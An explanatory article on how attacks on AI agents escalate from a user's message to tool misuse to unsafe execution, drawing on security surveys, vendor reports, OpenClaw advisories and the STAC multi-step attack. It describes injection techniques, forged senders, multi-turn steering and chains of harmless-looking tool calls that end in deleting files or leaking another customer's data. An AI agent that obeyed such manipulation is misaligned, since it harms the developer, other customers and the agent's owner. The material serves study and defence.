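# How a single attack on an AI agent escalates from user input to tool use to unsafe execution

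## The boundaries between a user's request and its effects

An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) running in a loop with software that lets it call tools and act on the results. The US standards institute NIST similarly defines an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. People use agents to write code, operate browsers and automate office work. When an agent goes wrong, it can not only produce bad text, as a chatbot can, but also delete files or give one customer's records to another.

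In one kind of attack on an AI agent, a user's message overrides the agent's instructions, the agent then chooses tools that serve the attacker, and a tool finally runs something that should never have run. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "sequential escalation" in their survey of research on agent security, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. Understanding it requires some idea of what the parts of an agent pass to one another and what each handover should permit.

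### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The software first assembles a prompt containing a system message, tool definitions, general instructions, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment that limits what commands can read, change or contact), the current working folder and, finally, the user's input. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

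The model then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the function is a shell, a program that accepts typed commands, and the argument is a command that prints a project's README file. The surrounding software, not the model, executes the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

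Text added to the prompt stays there through later turns of the conversation, until the software compresses the history to make room. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, which saves computation. So a sentence that a user typed at the start is usually still in the prompt at the fortieth tool call.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

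### Trust and authority

Trust here is how far a system relies on a piece of content without checking it. Authority is the right to have an instruction followed. Either can exist without the other. A figure from a company's own database may deserve full trust as data, but it has no authority to direct the agent. A customer has the authority to ask for a chart, but the system shouldn't take the customer's word for which account is theirs.

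OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system messages from OpenAI, then the developer who built the application, then the user, and then default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants them some. The application, not the model, labels each message with its role. Whether the model respects that ranking depends on how well OpenAI has trained it, and the company acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

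The idea of a trust boundary is older than AI agents. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, compares it to a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross the line safely. A program violates the boundary when it mixes both kinds of data in one data structure or message. Taken literally, that describes an agent's ordinary prompt, which puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page in one sequence. Role labels record where each part came from, but the model still reads all of it, and the labels only guide how it treats each part.

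A wider definition of trust boundaries works better for agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, defines them as interfaces across which assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorisation may fail. By this definition, an agent has several trust boundaries, and a request crosses them one after another before it has an effect.

### Five boundaries, or seven

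Jing and colleagues count five boundaries between a user's request and its effects. At the user-agent boundary, a user's message should remain a request and not become privileged control. They describe this boundary as usually the first exposed interface, because an agent has to distinguish instructions from data before it does anything else.

The agent-tool boundary is where the agent chooses a tool and its arguments and receives the result. Tools should extend what the agent can do without controlling its decisions. An agent can fail here by picking the wrong tool, passing unsafe arguments or trusting malicious output. It can also make a series of calls that each look harmless but are unsafe in combination.

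At the agent-execution boundary, a decision becomes a real effect, such as running code or changing a file. Jing and colleagues want planning and action kept far enough apart that an unsafe decision can be checked, delayed or blocked before it does damage. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) places the boundary between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened", and calls it the only place where enforcement is possible. This is a stronger claim than Jing and colleagues make, since they discuss defences at every boundary. But it has a sound basis, because text in a prompt can influence what the model proposes, while software at this boundary can refuse to carry the proposal out. One agent may also have several such boundaries of unequal strength. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the agent's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails.

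The agent-tool and agent-execution boundaries are easy to confuse because a single tool call passes through both. The agent decides to run a script and writes it at the agent-tool boundary, and the script runs at the agent-execution boundary.

The remaining two boundaries are agent-agent, where agents exchange messages and delegate work, and system-environment, where outside content such as web pages, documents and emails comes in. Sequential escalation crosses the user-agent, agent-tool and agent-execution boundaries in that order and doesn't need either of these two.

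Chen and colleagues count seven boundaries. Like Jing and colleagues, they include those between user and agent, between outside content and agent, and between agent and tool. Jing and colleagues have a single execution boundary, but Chen and colleagues use two, one between planning and execution and one between the running tool and the host computer, so that they can ask whether a compromise stays contained once the code is running. They add boundaries between stored memory and future sessions and between an organisation and its software suppliers, but have no separate boundary between agents. Both papers observe that a single attack may cross several boundaries in sequence. Five boundaries are enough to describe the chain, though the split between tool and host becomes useful at its last step.

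### What an interface may pass

Drawing boundaries helps only if there is some way to tell a proper crossing from an improper one. Jing and colleagues give each interface *i* a contract:

Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ)

The letters stand for the trust, authority, capability and state that the interface allows to pass. The survey does not define each term, but on a plain reading, trust is how far the receiving side may rely on the content without checking it, authority is whose instructions the content may carry, capability is the range of actions it can trigger, and state is what it may change or leave behind.

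A transfer *x*, which could be a message, a tool call or a returned result, violates isolation only when its effective attributes exceed the contract. Crossing an interface is not unsafe in itself, since an agent must do so to do any work. Effective attributes are those a transfer has in practice, which may differ from its label. For example, a customer's message is labelled "user", but if the agent follows it instead of the developer's rules, the message effectively has the developer's authority.

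Jing and colleagues represent a whole incident as a causal trace τ = (x₁, …, xₙ), the series of transfers that led to the outcome. The primary boundary is the earliest interface in that trace whose contract a transfer violated, and anything that happens at later boundaries is propagation. The primary boundary is therefore system-environment for an attack through a poisoned web page, agent-tool for malicious output from a tool's interface, and agent-execution for generated code that reads credentials.

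This leaves an awkward case. A later boundary can take part in an attack without any obvious breach of its own contract. Suppose a tool may read a customer's orders, and an agent under someone else's influence reads exactly those orders. The call stays within the tool's capability, and only the reason for it is wrong. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, start from this problem: the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. They propose checking four properties:

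- task alignment: the agent pursues an authorised objective;
- action alignment: each individual action serves that objective;
- source authorisation: the commands come from authenticated sources;
- data isolation: information flows respect the boundaries between privileges.

The authority term of the contract could cover all this only if the interface had a record of where each call came from. An ordinary tool call doesn't carry that information. The one in Bolin's example contains a function name, the arguments and an identification number, with no record of which text prompted it.

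Jing and colleagues do not explain how to compute an effective attribute either, and they concede that assigning a paper to its first violated boundary takes judgement. Their rule works well enough for sorting cases, which is its purpose.

The survey covers sequential escalation in only a few sentences. Jing and colleagues describe the steps and infer that robustness at one interface does not guarantee the safety of the system. They call the pattern common based on their reading of the literature, but they don't count how often it occurs and report no experiment on it. They also list propagation across boundaries among the less systematically studied topics, and say that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time.

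### A sales-data assistant

A hypothetical company illustrates the contracts. It runs an online marketplace, and its customers are the small shops that sell through it. Each shop can ask an assistant about its own sales. The assistant has one tool that queries the sales database and another that runs Python code, which the model writes on the spot to draw charts.

A customer logs in and asks for a bar chart of monthly sales over the past year. The prompt now contains the developer's instructions (including the rule that the assistant may query only the asking customer's rows), the definitions of the two tools, and the request. The model writes a call to the query tool, and the software runs it and adds twelve monthly totals to the context. The model then calls the Python tool with a short chart script, which the software runs to produce an image. By the time the model writes a closing sentence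 and the turn ends, the request has crossed all three boundaries without breaking any contract.

Written out, the contracts look like this:

| | User-agent boundary | Agent-tool boundary | Agent-execution boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The login establishes who the customer is. The text of the message stays untrusted. | Tools check the arguments they receive. Query results count as figures, never as instructions. | The script counts as untrusted code, even though the company's own agent wrote it. |
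| Authority | The customer may ask about its own sales. It may not change the developer's rules or act for another customer. | Every call acts for the logged-in customer and nobody else. | The script acts for that customer, without the company's passwords or keys. |
| Capability | The message may lead to reading that customer's rows and drawing charts. | The query tool reads that customer's rows. The Python tool accepts those rows and a chart script. | The script may compute on the rows and write one image. It may not use the network, open other files or start other programs. |
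| State | The message lasts for this conversation and alters no stored instructions. | The database stays as it was. Results last for this conversation. | The script writes to a temporary folder, which the software deletes after the run. |

The developer intends these contracts, but writing them down does not enforce them. Suppose the rule about rows exists only as a sentence in the developer's instructions, while the database account behind the query tool can read every customer's sales. Suppose too that the Python runs on the company's server, where it can open files and network connections. Nobody would notice either gap as long as customers asked only for bar charts.

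### Attackers and accidents

In a sequential escalation, the user is the attacker. NIST classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, who writes instructions in their message to override more trusted ones, such as the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something, such as a document or web page, that the agent will read while working for an innocent user, and need not use the application themselves.

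Chen and colleagues open their review with an indirect attack. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent issues (bug reports and requests) in a software project. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's permissions, so the logs contain only ordinary-looking tool calls.

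Who needs protection depends on whether the injection is direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the sales-data company has to protect itself and its other customers from the user, while in an indirect one the user is often the victim. The trace of a direct injection starts at the user-agent boundary and that of an indirect one starts at the system-environment boundary, but both can then follow the same path through tools and execution.

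Some cases have features of both direct and indirect prompt injection. If a customer pastes in a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions, the instructions arrive in the user's own message, but the customer isn't the attacker. This is indirect under NIST's test. OpenAI's ranking leads to the same classification because quoted text has no authority, but only if something marks the email as a quotation.

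Agents also do damage without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It groups this with an assistant misled by a malicious website, since in both cases the assistant pursues the wrong objective. NIST's 2026 notice treats adversarial attacks and harmful behaviour by an uncompromised model as separate kinds of risk. This separation is more useful for tracing an incident.

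Suppose a user asks the sales assistant for a bar chart, and it writes a faulty script that fills the server's disk. This breaks the execution contract just as an attack would, and a sandbox with a storage limit would stop either one. But the script's trace leads back to an ordinary request for a chart, so the primary boundary is agent-execution, and no failure propagated to it from an earlier boundary. In a sequential escalation, the trace leads back through the tool call to a message that someone wrote to get that result.

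## How user input takes control of an agent

A user takes control of an agent by writing text that changes what the model treats as its task. The user's text and the developer's instructions reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so only the model's training makes it give the developer's instructions priority.

### Priority as learned behaviour

Parameterised queries protect databases from a similar attack, SQL injection. The programmer fixes the command in advance and a visitor's text can only fill a slot in it, so the database can't run that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore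 thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they can fix SQL injection.

Role labels don't change this, since a model follows them only as far as it was trained to. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers fix the labels during training, so models learn fewer than five levels of privilege. Even with so few levels, a model can internally give a user's request more weight than a conflicting system instruction, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes.

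A model's learned priority among instructions is less reliable than a file permission, which is enforced the same way on every request. The model follows the priority correctly with some probability, and that probability depends on wording the attacker chooses.

### Overriding the instructions outright

The simplest attack is to tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recalls that an early test at the company Preamble did this around the time researchers first identified the problem in 2022.

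Attackers have since found many other ways to make the same request. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, hold the request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker can change. They arrive at six things:

- the instruction itself, such as a command to ignore what came before or an extra step added to a legitimate task;
- its apparent source, as when a user formats text to look like a system message or invents an earlier turn of the conversation;
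- its legibility, through encoding, translation or misspelling that a filter misses but the model can still read;
- the reason to comply, such as a claim to be an administrator or a looming deadline;
- the situation, for instance a role-play or a special operating mode;
- the form of the response, such as a required opening or a ban on refusing.

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, with a human check on a sample. Only 38.3% of the templates relied on one of the six techniques alone, and the median template combined two.

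The Fake Chain-of-Thought attack, which OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red discovered, is a recent way of forging the source of an input. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the attack supplies a fake one. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

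An attacker doesn't have to ask for anything a model would normally refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which attacks the safety training that makes a model refuse to help with, say, a weapon. An injection may break only the application's rules. For example, another shop's sales figures are off limits only because of the developer's instruction, not because they are dangerous content.

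McHugh draws a related distinction between getting past a model's refusals and getting an agent to misuse permissions it already has. The paper describes an authorised test on an account-management system with several agents. The attacker's message looked like an ordinary handoff between agents and claimed that the session was an approved diagnostic. This led the receiving agent to treat an unusual request as part of its job.

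### Steering over several turns

A user who can't override the agent in one message may be able to do it gradually. Each message asks for slightly more than the last, and each answer makes the next request look like a continuation. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as an appeal to commitment, a familiar persuasion technique, spread over a conversation. Earlier text also stays in the prompt, so the model's past concessions are part of the input for every later reply.

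Jing and colleagues list two more methods, scattering hints across a conversation and overloading a long context. They conclude that many systems look safer in one-shot tests than they are in realistic sessions.

OpenAI now tests its models against attackers who probe over several turns and adjust to the answers. A model passes a test of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, does better on this test than earlier models. The test covers jailbreaks, though, so it's only indirect evidence about whether a user can patiently talk an agent out of the developer's rules.

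### Influence that outlasts the conversation

Some agents keep notes between sessions. A user can plant a false fact or a standing instruction in those notes, and the agent will read it later as part of a new prompt. Jing and colleagues call this persistence the strongest recent trend in attacks at the user-agent boundary.

Damianakis and Psounis summarise how several developers rank the text that a model reads. In these rankings, a user's message has medium authority, and notes that an agent extracts automatically have none. A user's sentence should therefore lose its authority when the agent stores it as a note. But if the application inserts stored notes beside the developer's instructions without marking their source, the sentence may gain authority instead.

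If the agent keeps separate notes for each customer, planted text mostly affects the attacker's own later sessions, but if all customers share the notes, it can redirect the agent while someone else is using it. McHugh records persistence separately from delivery because an attack can enter through one person's chat and act in a later session. The primary boundary is still user-agent, even if the harm appears weeks later in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious.

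### Why a user would attack their own agent

One reason a user might attack an assistant that already does what they ask is that the agent can do more than the user can. If the sales assistant's database account can read every shop's records, a customer who controls the assistant can read them too, which harms the company and its other customers. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone leads it to use its own privileges on behalf of a person who lacks them.

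David C relays a proposed rule that would remove this motive. Under the rule, a model's privileges would drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant built this way could read only the rows belonging to the customer it is answering, so a customer who took it over would gain nothing.

The rule doesn't help when the attacker is logged in as someone else. A thief with a shop owner's password also has the owner's privileges, so the assistant will give the thief that shop's records without breaking any instruction. The thief needs an injection only to get more than the account allows.

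An attacker can achieve much the same effect without a stolen password by forging a sender's identity. The system treats the message as coming from a trusted sender, and the victim is whoever the agent works for. This is particularly dangerous with a personal agent that can read its owner's files and run commands on their computer.

Finally, an innocent user may paste in hostile text, as with the supplier's email described earlier. The user is then the victim, along with anyone whose data they can reach. The "user" label covers the whole message, including the pasted part. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that a message "is not inherently an instruction or data". The model has to work out from context which parts are instructions and which are data.

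### Forged senders in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Each messaging service, such as Telegram or Slack, has a channel adapter that receives its messages. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist of people the owner has approved, then passes the message to the agent, which can run shell commands.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 advisories (reports of security flaws) that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Its detailed analysis of the channel adapters covers the 35 advisories about them in a February snapshot. By April there were 119. In 13 of the 35, the adapter accepted a display name or username as proof of identity, even though people can change these names.

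Nextcloud Talk, one of the affected services, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw's adapter checked both against the allowlist. If an owner had approved "alice", any Nextcloud user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

The Telegram adapter let owners approve senders by username as well as by permanent numeric ID. Somebody else can claim a username after its holder gives it up, so an owner who had approved a friend could end up trusting a stranger. OpenClaw's tests checked that matching by username worked, because the developers regarded it as a feature. To fix the flaw, they stopped accepting usernames and changed the test to expect username matching to fail. They also wrote a repair tool that looks up the numeric ID behind each username in an owner's existing settings.

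Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the recurrence to developers building each adapter independently, following the conventions of its messaging service, with no shared code for checking identity. A single shared function, audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws. Ten other advisories in the same group of 35 concern adapters that failed to verify that incoming requests came from the messaging service, which also lets an attacker forge a sender.

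These flaws break the user-agent boundary before the model reads the message. The adapter identifies the sender, and the rest of the system relies on that identification. Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would obey an impostor, because the message appears to come from an approved person. The message also needs no special wording, so a filter that looks for injections has nothing to detect. Under the interface contract, the system should have verified the sender's name before giving the message that person's authority.

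Identity flaws can be fixed completely because a numeric ID either matches or doesn't. By April, only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that reaches the model, while 119 concerned the channel adapters. These counts may understate how common injection is, because an advisory usually records a bug that someone can patch, and a model's tendency to follow the wrong instruction isn't that kind of bug.

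### Training models to rank instructions

When the sender is genuine, developers rely mainly on training the model to follow the right instruction. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using three priority levels and language models as graders, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, concluded of an early model trained this way, "System instructions are not a security boundary!"

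OpenAI's newer method has four levels, in the order system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the *i*-th role's instructions accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

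Under this definition, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. If the developer restricts the sales assistant to the rows of the shop that is asking, and a customer demands every shop's rows, no response can satisfy both. The model therefore does not follow the customer's demand, though it would still follow an ordinary request for a bar chart. This depends on the developer having stated the restriction, because otherwise the customer's demand would not conflict with any higher-ranked instruction.

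Guo and colleagues train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well. Each exercise contains a high-priority instruction (never reveal this PIN, for example), a blank for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the response. A second model fills in the blank. It drafts an attack, tries it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result, so the attacks get harder as the model in training improves.

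The tasks are easy so that a failure reflects the wrong priority rather than a lack of ability. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, because otherwise the model could score well by refusing everything.

After the training, GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted 88.2% of attacks by people who adapted their attempts to it, up from 63.8%. In a separate test of conflicts between developer and user, like the one the sales assistant faces, OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, so it still got about one conflict in twenty wrong. Its performance in ordinary chat declined modestly, with its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 0.71 to 0.66.

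### Separating instructions from data

Another approach is to mark which text is data. With structured queries, the application sends instructions and data in separate parts, and the developer trains the model to follow only the instructions part. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks untrusted passages within the prompt.

David C agrees that marking untrusted text can make injection harder, but says all such methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. Embrace The Red had already objected in 2024 that simply wrapping untrusted text in quotation marks or other delimiters doesn't prevent injection, since an attacker can write delimiters too.

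Separation also works better for documents than for user messages. An application can declare a web page to be pure data, but an assistant has to follow at least some of the instructions in a user's message to be useful. Separation could help with pasted text if the application has a separate field for it and people use that field.

### What current models resist

Developers now publish figures on how often injections succeed, but the figures measure different things. In the table below, the average rates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Astra rates are 100% minus the resistance rates in OpenAI's system card. The Claude figures originally come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.8's browser agent, and the others appear in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved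 browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Kind of injection | What the developer measured | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | Average over GPT-Red's attacks | about 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct | Average over GPT-Red's attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | Average over GPT-Red's attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | Average over GPT-Red's attacks | 0.21% |
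| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect | Browser agent, per attempt, without safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect | Browser agent, per attempt, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

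Only the first two rows concern a user who attacks the agent directly, and their results may make the problem look closer to solved than it is. An average can hide a weak spot. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on about 0.05% of direct attacks overall, but OpenAI's published bound for the Fake Chain-of-Thought attack alone is 10%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as test them, so the rates reflect resistance to an attacker the models were trained against. GPT-Red is still a strong attacker. In an indirect-injection test against GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

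An attacker can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 1,000 tries at a 0.01% success rate would give the attacker roughly a 10% chance of getting through at least once. And a company gets this resistance only if its agent runs on one of these models, but many companies will choose an older or cheaper one.

### The sales assistant changes its task

Suppose the sales-data company has chosen such a model, and a customer wants to see how rival shops are doing. The customer poses as one of the company's analysts, says a review of the whole market has been approved, and asks for a chart comparing every shop. A more patient customer might first ask for an ordinary chart, then how it compares with the category average, and then which shops make up that average.

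If either approach works, the model treats comparing all the shops as its task. The developer's rule about rows is still in the prompt, but the model no longer applies it.

The agent is now working towards the attacker's goal, with whatever access the company gave it. So far the model has only read and written text, so the attacker doesn't yet have the other shops' figures. To get them, the agent has to call the query tool with arguments that reach those shops' records in the database, and the tool has to accept the call.

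## How a controlled agent misuses its tools

An agent that has taken on an attacker's task needs tool calls to carry it out. The attacker can steer those calls through the four failures that Jing and colleagues list at the agent-tool boundary: the agent picks the wrong tool, passes the wrong arguments, trusts a hostile result, or makes permitted calls in a harmful order.

### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

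An agent chooses among tools by reading their names and descriptions, so whoever writes those can influence the choice. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested this on agents that use tools offered by web pages. Giving a malicious tool a plausible business-like name, without manipulating its description, led agents to call it in 39% of trials on average. The rate was 55% for GPT-5.4, 50% for Claude Opus and 12% for Gemini 2.5.

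Once the agent chooses a harmful tool, the harm usually follows without another decision by the model. *SEAL* (2026) tested a tool whose code deletes a local file as soon as it runs. In a test with Google Maps tools on a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the tool deleted the file every time the agent called it.

Both attacks require someone who can add a tool to the agent's list, which an ordinary user usually can't do. But a user can steer the agent towards a legitimate tool that is more powerful than the task needs. At the sales-data company, the query tool might block access to another shop's rows, while the Python tool can connect to the same database. A customer who wants those rows would then try to get the agent to write a script instead of a query.

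In a wrong-arguments attack, the agent calls the right tool but passes it a value that serves the attacker. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who try to talk a shop's assistant into breaking the shop's written policy. One customer wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address, without the required approval. The shop would allow a refund to a gift card already on the account, so a check of only whether the assistant may issue refunds would miss the unapproved destination.

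### Hostile results and harmful orders

The software adds each tool's result to the prompt, and the model may treat text in that result as an instruction. *SEAL* also tested a tool that returns a fake security alert to make the agent abandon its work. In the Google Maps test, this worked for two-thirds of the calls. The deletion had worked for every call, presumably because it didn't depend on the model accepting a false claim.

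A user can exploit this trust by writing instructions into data the agent will read later. Suppose a shop owner on a marketplace hides instructions in a product name. When a marketplace employee asks the agent for a list of best-selling products, the query results include that name. If the agent follows the instructions, it does so with the employee's access.

Tool calls that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes an attacker who asks an office agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact, and then email the document to that contact. Each step is routine office work, so a rule applied to each call separately would have to allow all three or block ordinary work.

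Harm of this kind may become visible only late in a session. In *AgentHazard* (2026), the share of attacks that succeeded against an open-weight coding model running in OpenClaw rose from 29.9% after one round to 68.1% after all rounds.

### The confused deputy

In several of these cases the agent acts as a confused deputy, a term that the security researcher Norm Hardy introduced in 1988. In his example, the deputy was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form. It had permission to write usage statistics into a protected system folder, which also contained the billing file. A user asked the compiler to save its debugging output to the billing file. The user couldn't write to that file, but the compiler could, so it overwrote it.

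*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces the problem to four conditions. Let *U* be the user, *D* the deputy, and (*o*, *r*) the right to do *r* to an object *o*. A confused deputy occurs when

(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*) and (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*),

*U* sends *D* a request that causes *D* to exercise right *r* on object *o*. In Hardy's case, *o* is the billing file and *r* is the right to write to it.

In Siu and colleagues' version, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee may not read the personnel database, but the agent may, because it also does administrative work, and it runs the query with its own permissions. The employee uses a genuine login and asks plainly. The query succeeds because nobody checked whether this employee may see those records.

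*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why an agent is harder to secure than a compiler. An agent's decisions depend on the prompt and vary between runs, and the authority it uses comes from a mixture of people, software and services. The attacker's request may also arrive inside a document instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own permission was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who called it but cannot detect that a sentence in an email caused the call.

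The sales database also can't distinguish a legitimate call from a malicious one. A real analyst and a customer posing as one could each lead the assistant to request every shop's monthly totals. The two calls could be identical, including the company credentials attached to them. Only the conversation differs, and the database never receives it. If the software took the customer's identity from the login and attached it to every query, the database could refuse the customer's call even if the model treated the customer as an analyst.

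Some harmful calls don't require the agent to have more privileges than the user. An attacker using the account of someone who is allowed to delete a folder already has permission to delete it, but the agent may still refuse to destroy the only copy of something. Splitting the deletion into harmless-looking steps can help the attacker get past that refusal.

### Sequential Tool Attack Chaining

Jing-Jing Li and colleagues automated such attacks in Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC), first posted in September 2025. The attacker uses the ordinary user interface to lead the agent through two to six tool calls, all of which look harmless except the last.

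In one example, the user asks the agent to compress some files into archives, then delete the originals, then delete the archives. Compressing files is routine, and deleting the originals makes sense once the archives exist. The last request could also look like tidying up, unless the agent considers that the archives are now the only copies.

STAC builds and runs an attack with five language-model roles:

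1. A generator proposes a chain of calls that ends in a chosen kind of harm.
2. A verifier runs the calls in the test environment and revises the chain if they fail.
3. A prompt writer works backwards from the harmless calls to user messages that could plausibly have led to them. The messages and calls together form a conversation history.
4. A planner continues from that history and writes live messages to get the agent to make the last call. It adjusts them to the agent's replies, for up to three turns.
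5. A judge scores how far the attack got.

GPT-4.1 fills every role except that of the prompt writer, for which Li and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-32B.

Li and colleagues produced 483 cases this way. Some take place in four detailed simulations, covering banking, travel, office work and spam filtering, and the rest in 62 simpler ones. They then attacked agents built on eight models, from Mistral Small to GPT-4.1 and the largest Llama 3.1. On average, the attack fully reached its goal in 80.0% of cases after the first live turn and in 91.2% after the third. Seven of the eight agents ended above 90%. The other, Magistral Small, ended at 77.8%. It rarely refused, and they attribute its lower rate to the fact that it sometimes couldn't complete the task.

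The attacks were also hard to spot from the text alone. The judge rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's messages as harmful in themselves, and agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

### How much the chain contributes

The 91.2% result comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The agent under test started from the fabricated history, in which it appeared to have already made the early calls, so it had to decide only about the last one. A customer of a hosted assistant usually can't insert such a history and would have to get the agent to make each call live. The attacker also knew the simulated environment, including its data, and the benchmark contains only chains that the verifier had run successfully.

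Scoring is another weak point, since GPT-4.1 both generated the attacks and judged them. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the scores more consistent, because the judge can recognize the harm each attack was designed to cause. They also acknowledge that relying on one model family for judging may affect the results, and list human checking as future work. All eight target models date from 2024 and 2025.

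Li and colleagues also tested whether the attack needs the full chain. For the 390 cases in the four detailed simulations, they had the planner pursue the same goal with a single message and no history. This succeeded in 72.8% of cases, compared with 95.1% for the full chain, so one well-worded request was enough for most of the success. The chain added 22 percentage points, a substantial gain, but the larger problem was that these models often failed to recognise a harmful action even without a sequence leading up to it.

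STAC also beat two other multi-turn attacks. MT-AgentRisk, which splits a harmful task into smaller requests, reached 53.2%, and X-Teaming, originally an attack on chatbots, reached 61.5%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Li and colleagues had to limit agents to one tool call per user turn to make X-Teaming work, and they scored it with its own judge.

They also attacked GPT-4.1 outside the simulations, where it had real tools for handling files and operating a browser. These tools ran on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The attacker could see only the tools' descriptions and had to find out everything else by calling them. On 32 matched tasks, the attack succeeded 35.5% of the time with prepared chains and 12.5% without them. Preparation raised the success rate by a larger proportion than it did in the simulations,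 but with so few tasks, a few different outcomes would noticeably change the gap. Still, 35.5% is probably closer than 91.2% to what an outsider could have achieved against that model.

### Defence prompts against STAC

Li and colleagues tested defences that add text to the agent's prompt, which a company can do without retraining the model or rebuilding the agent. The table gives the attack success rates on GPT-4.1 over all 483 cases.

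| Defence | What it adds | After the first live turn | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks in the user's text, to set it apart from system instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Failure modes | A list of ten common agent failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarisation | An instruction to reason over the conversation history | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning | An instruction to weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
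| ToolShield | Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

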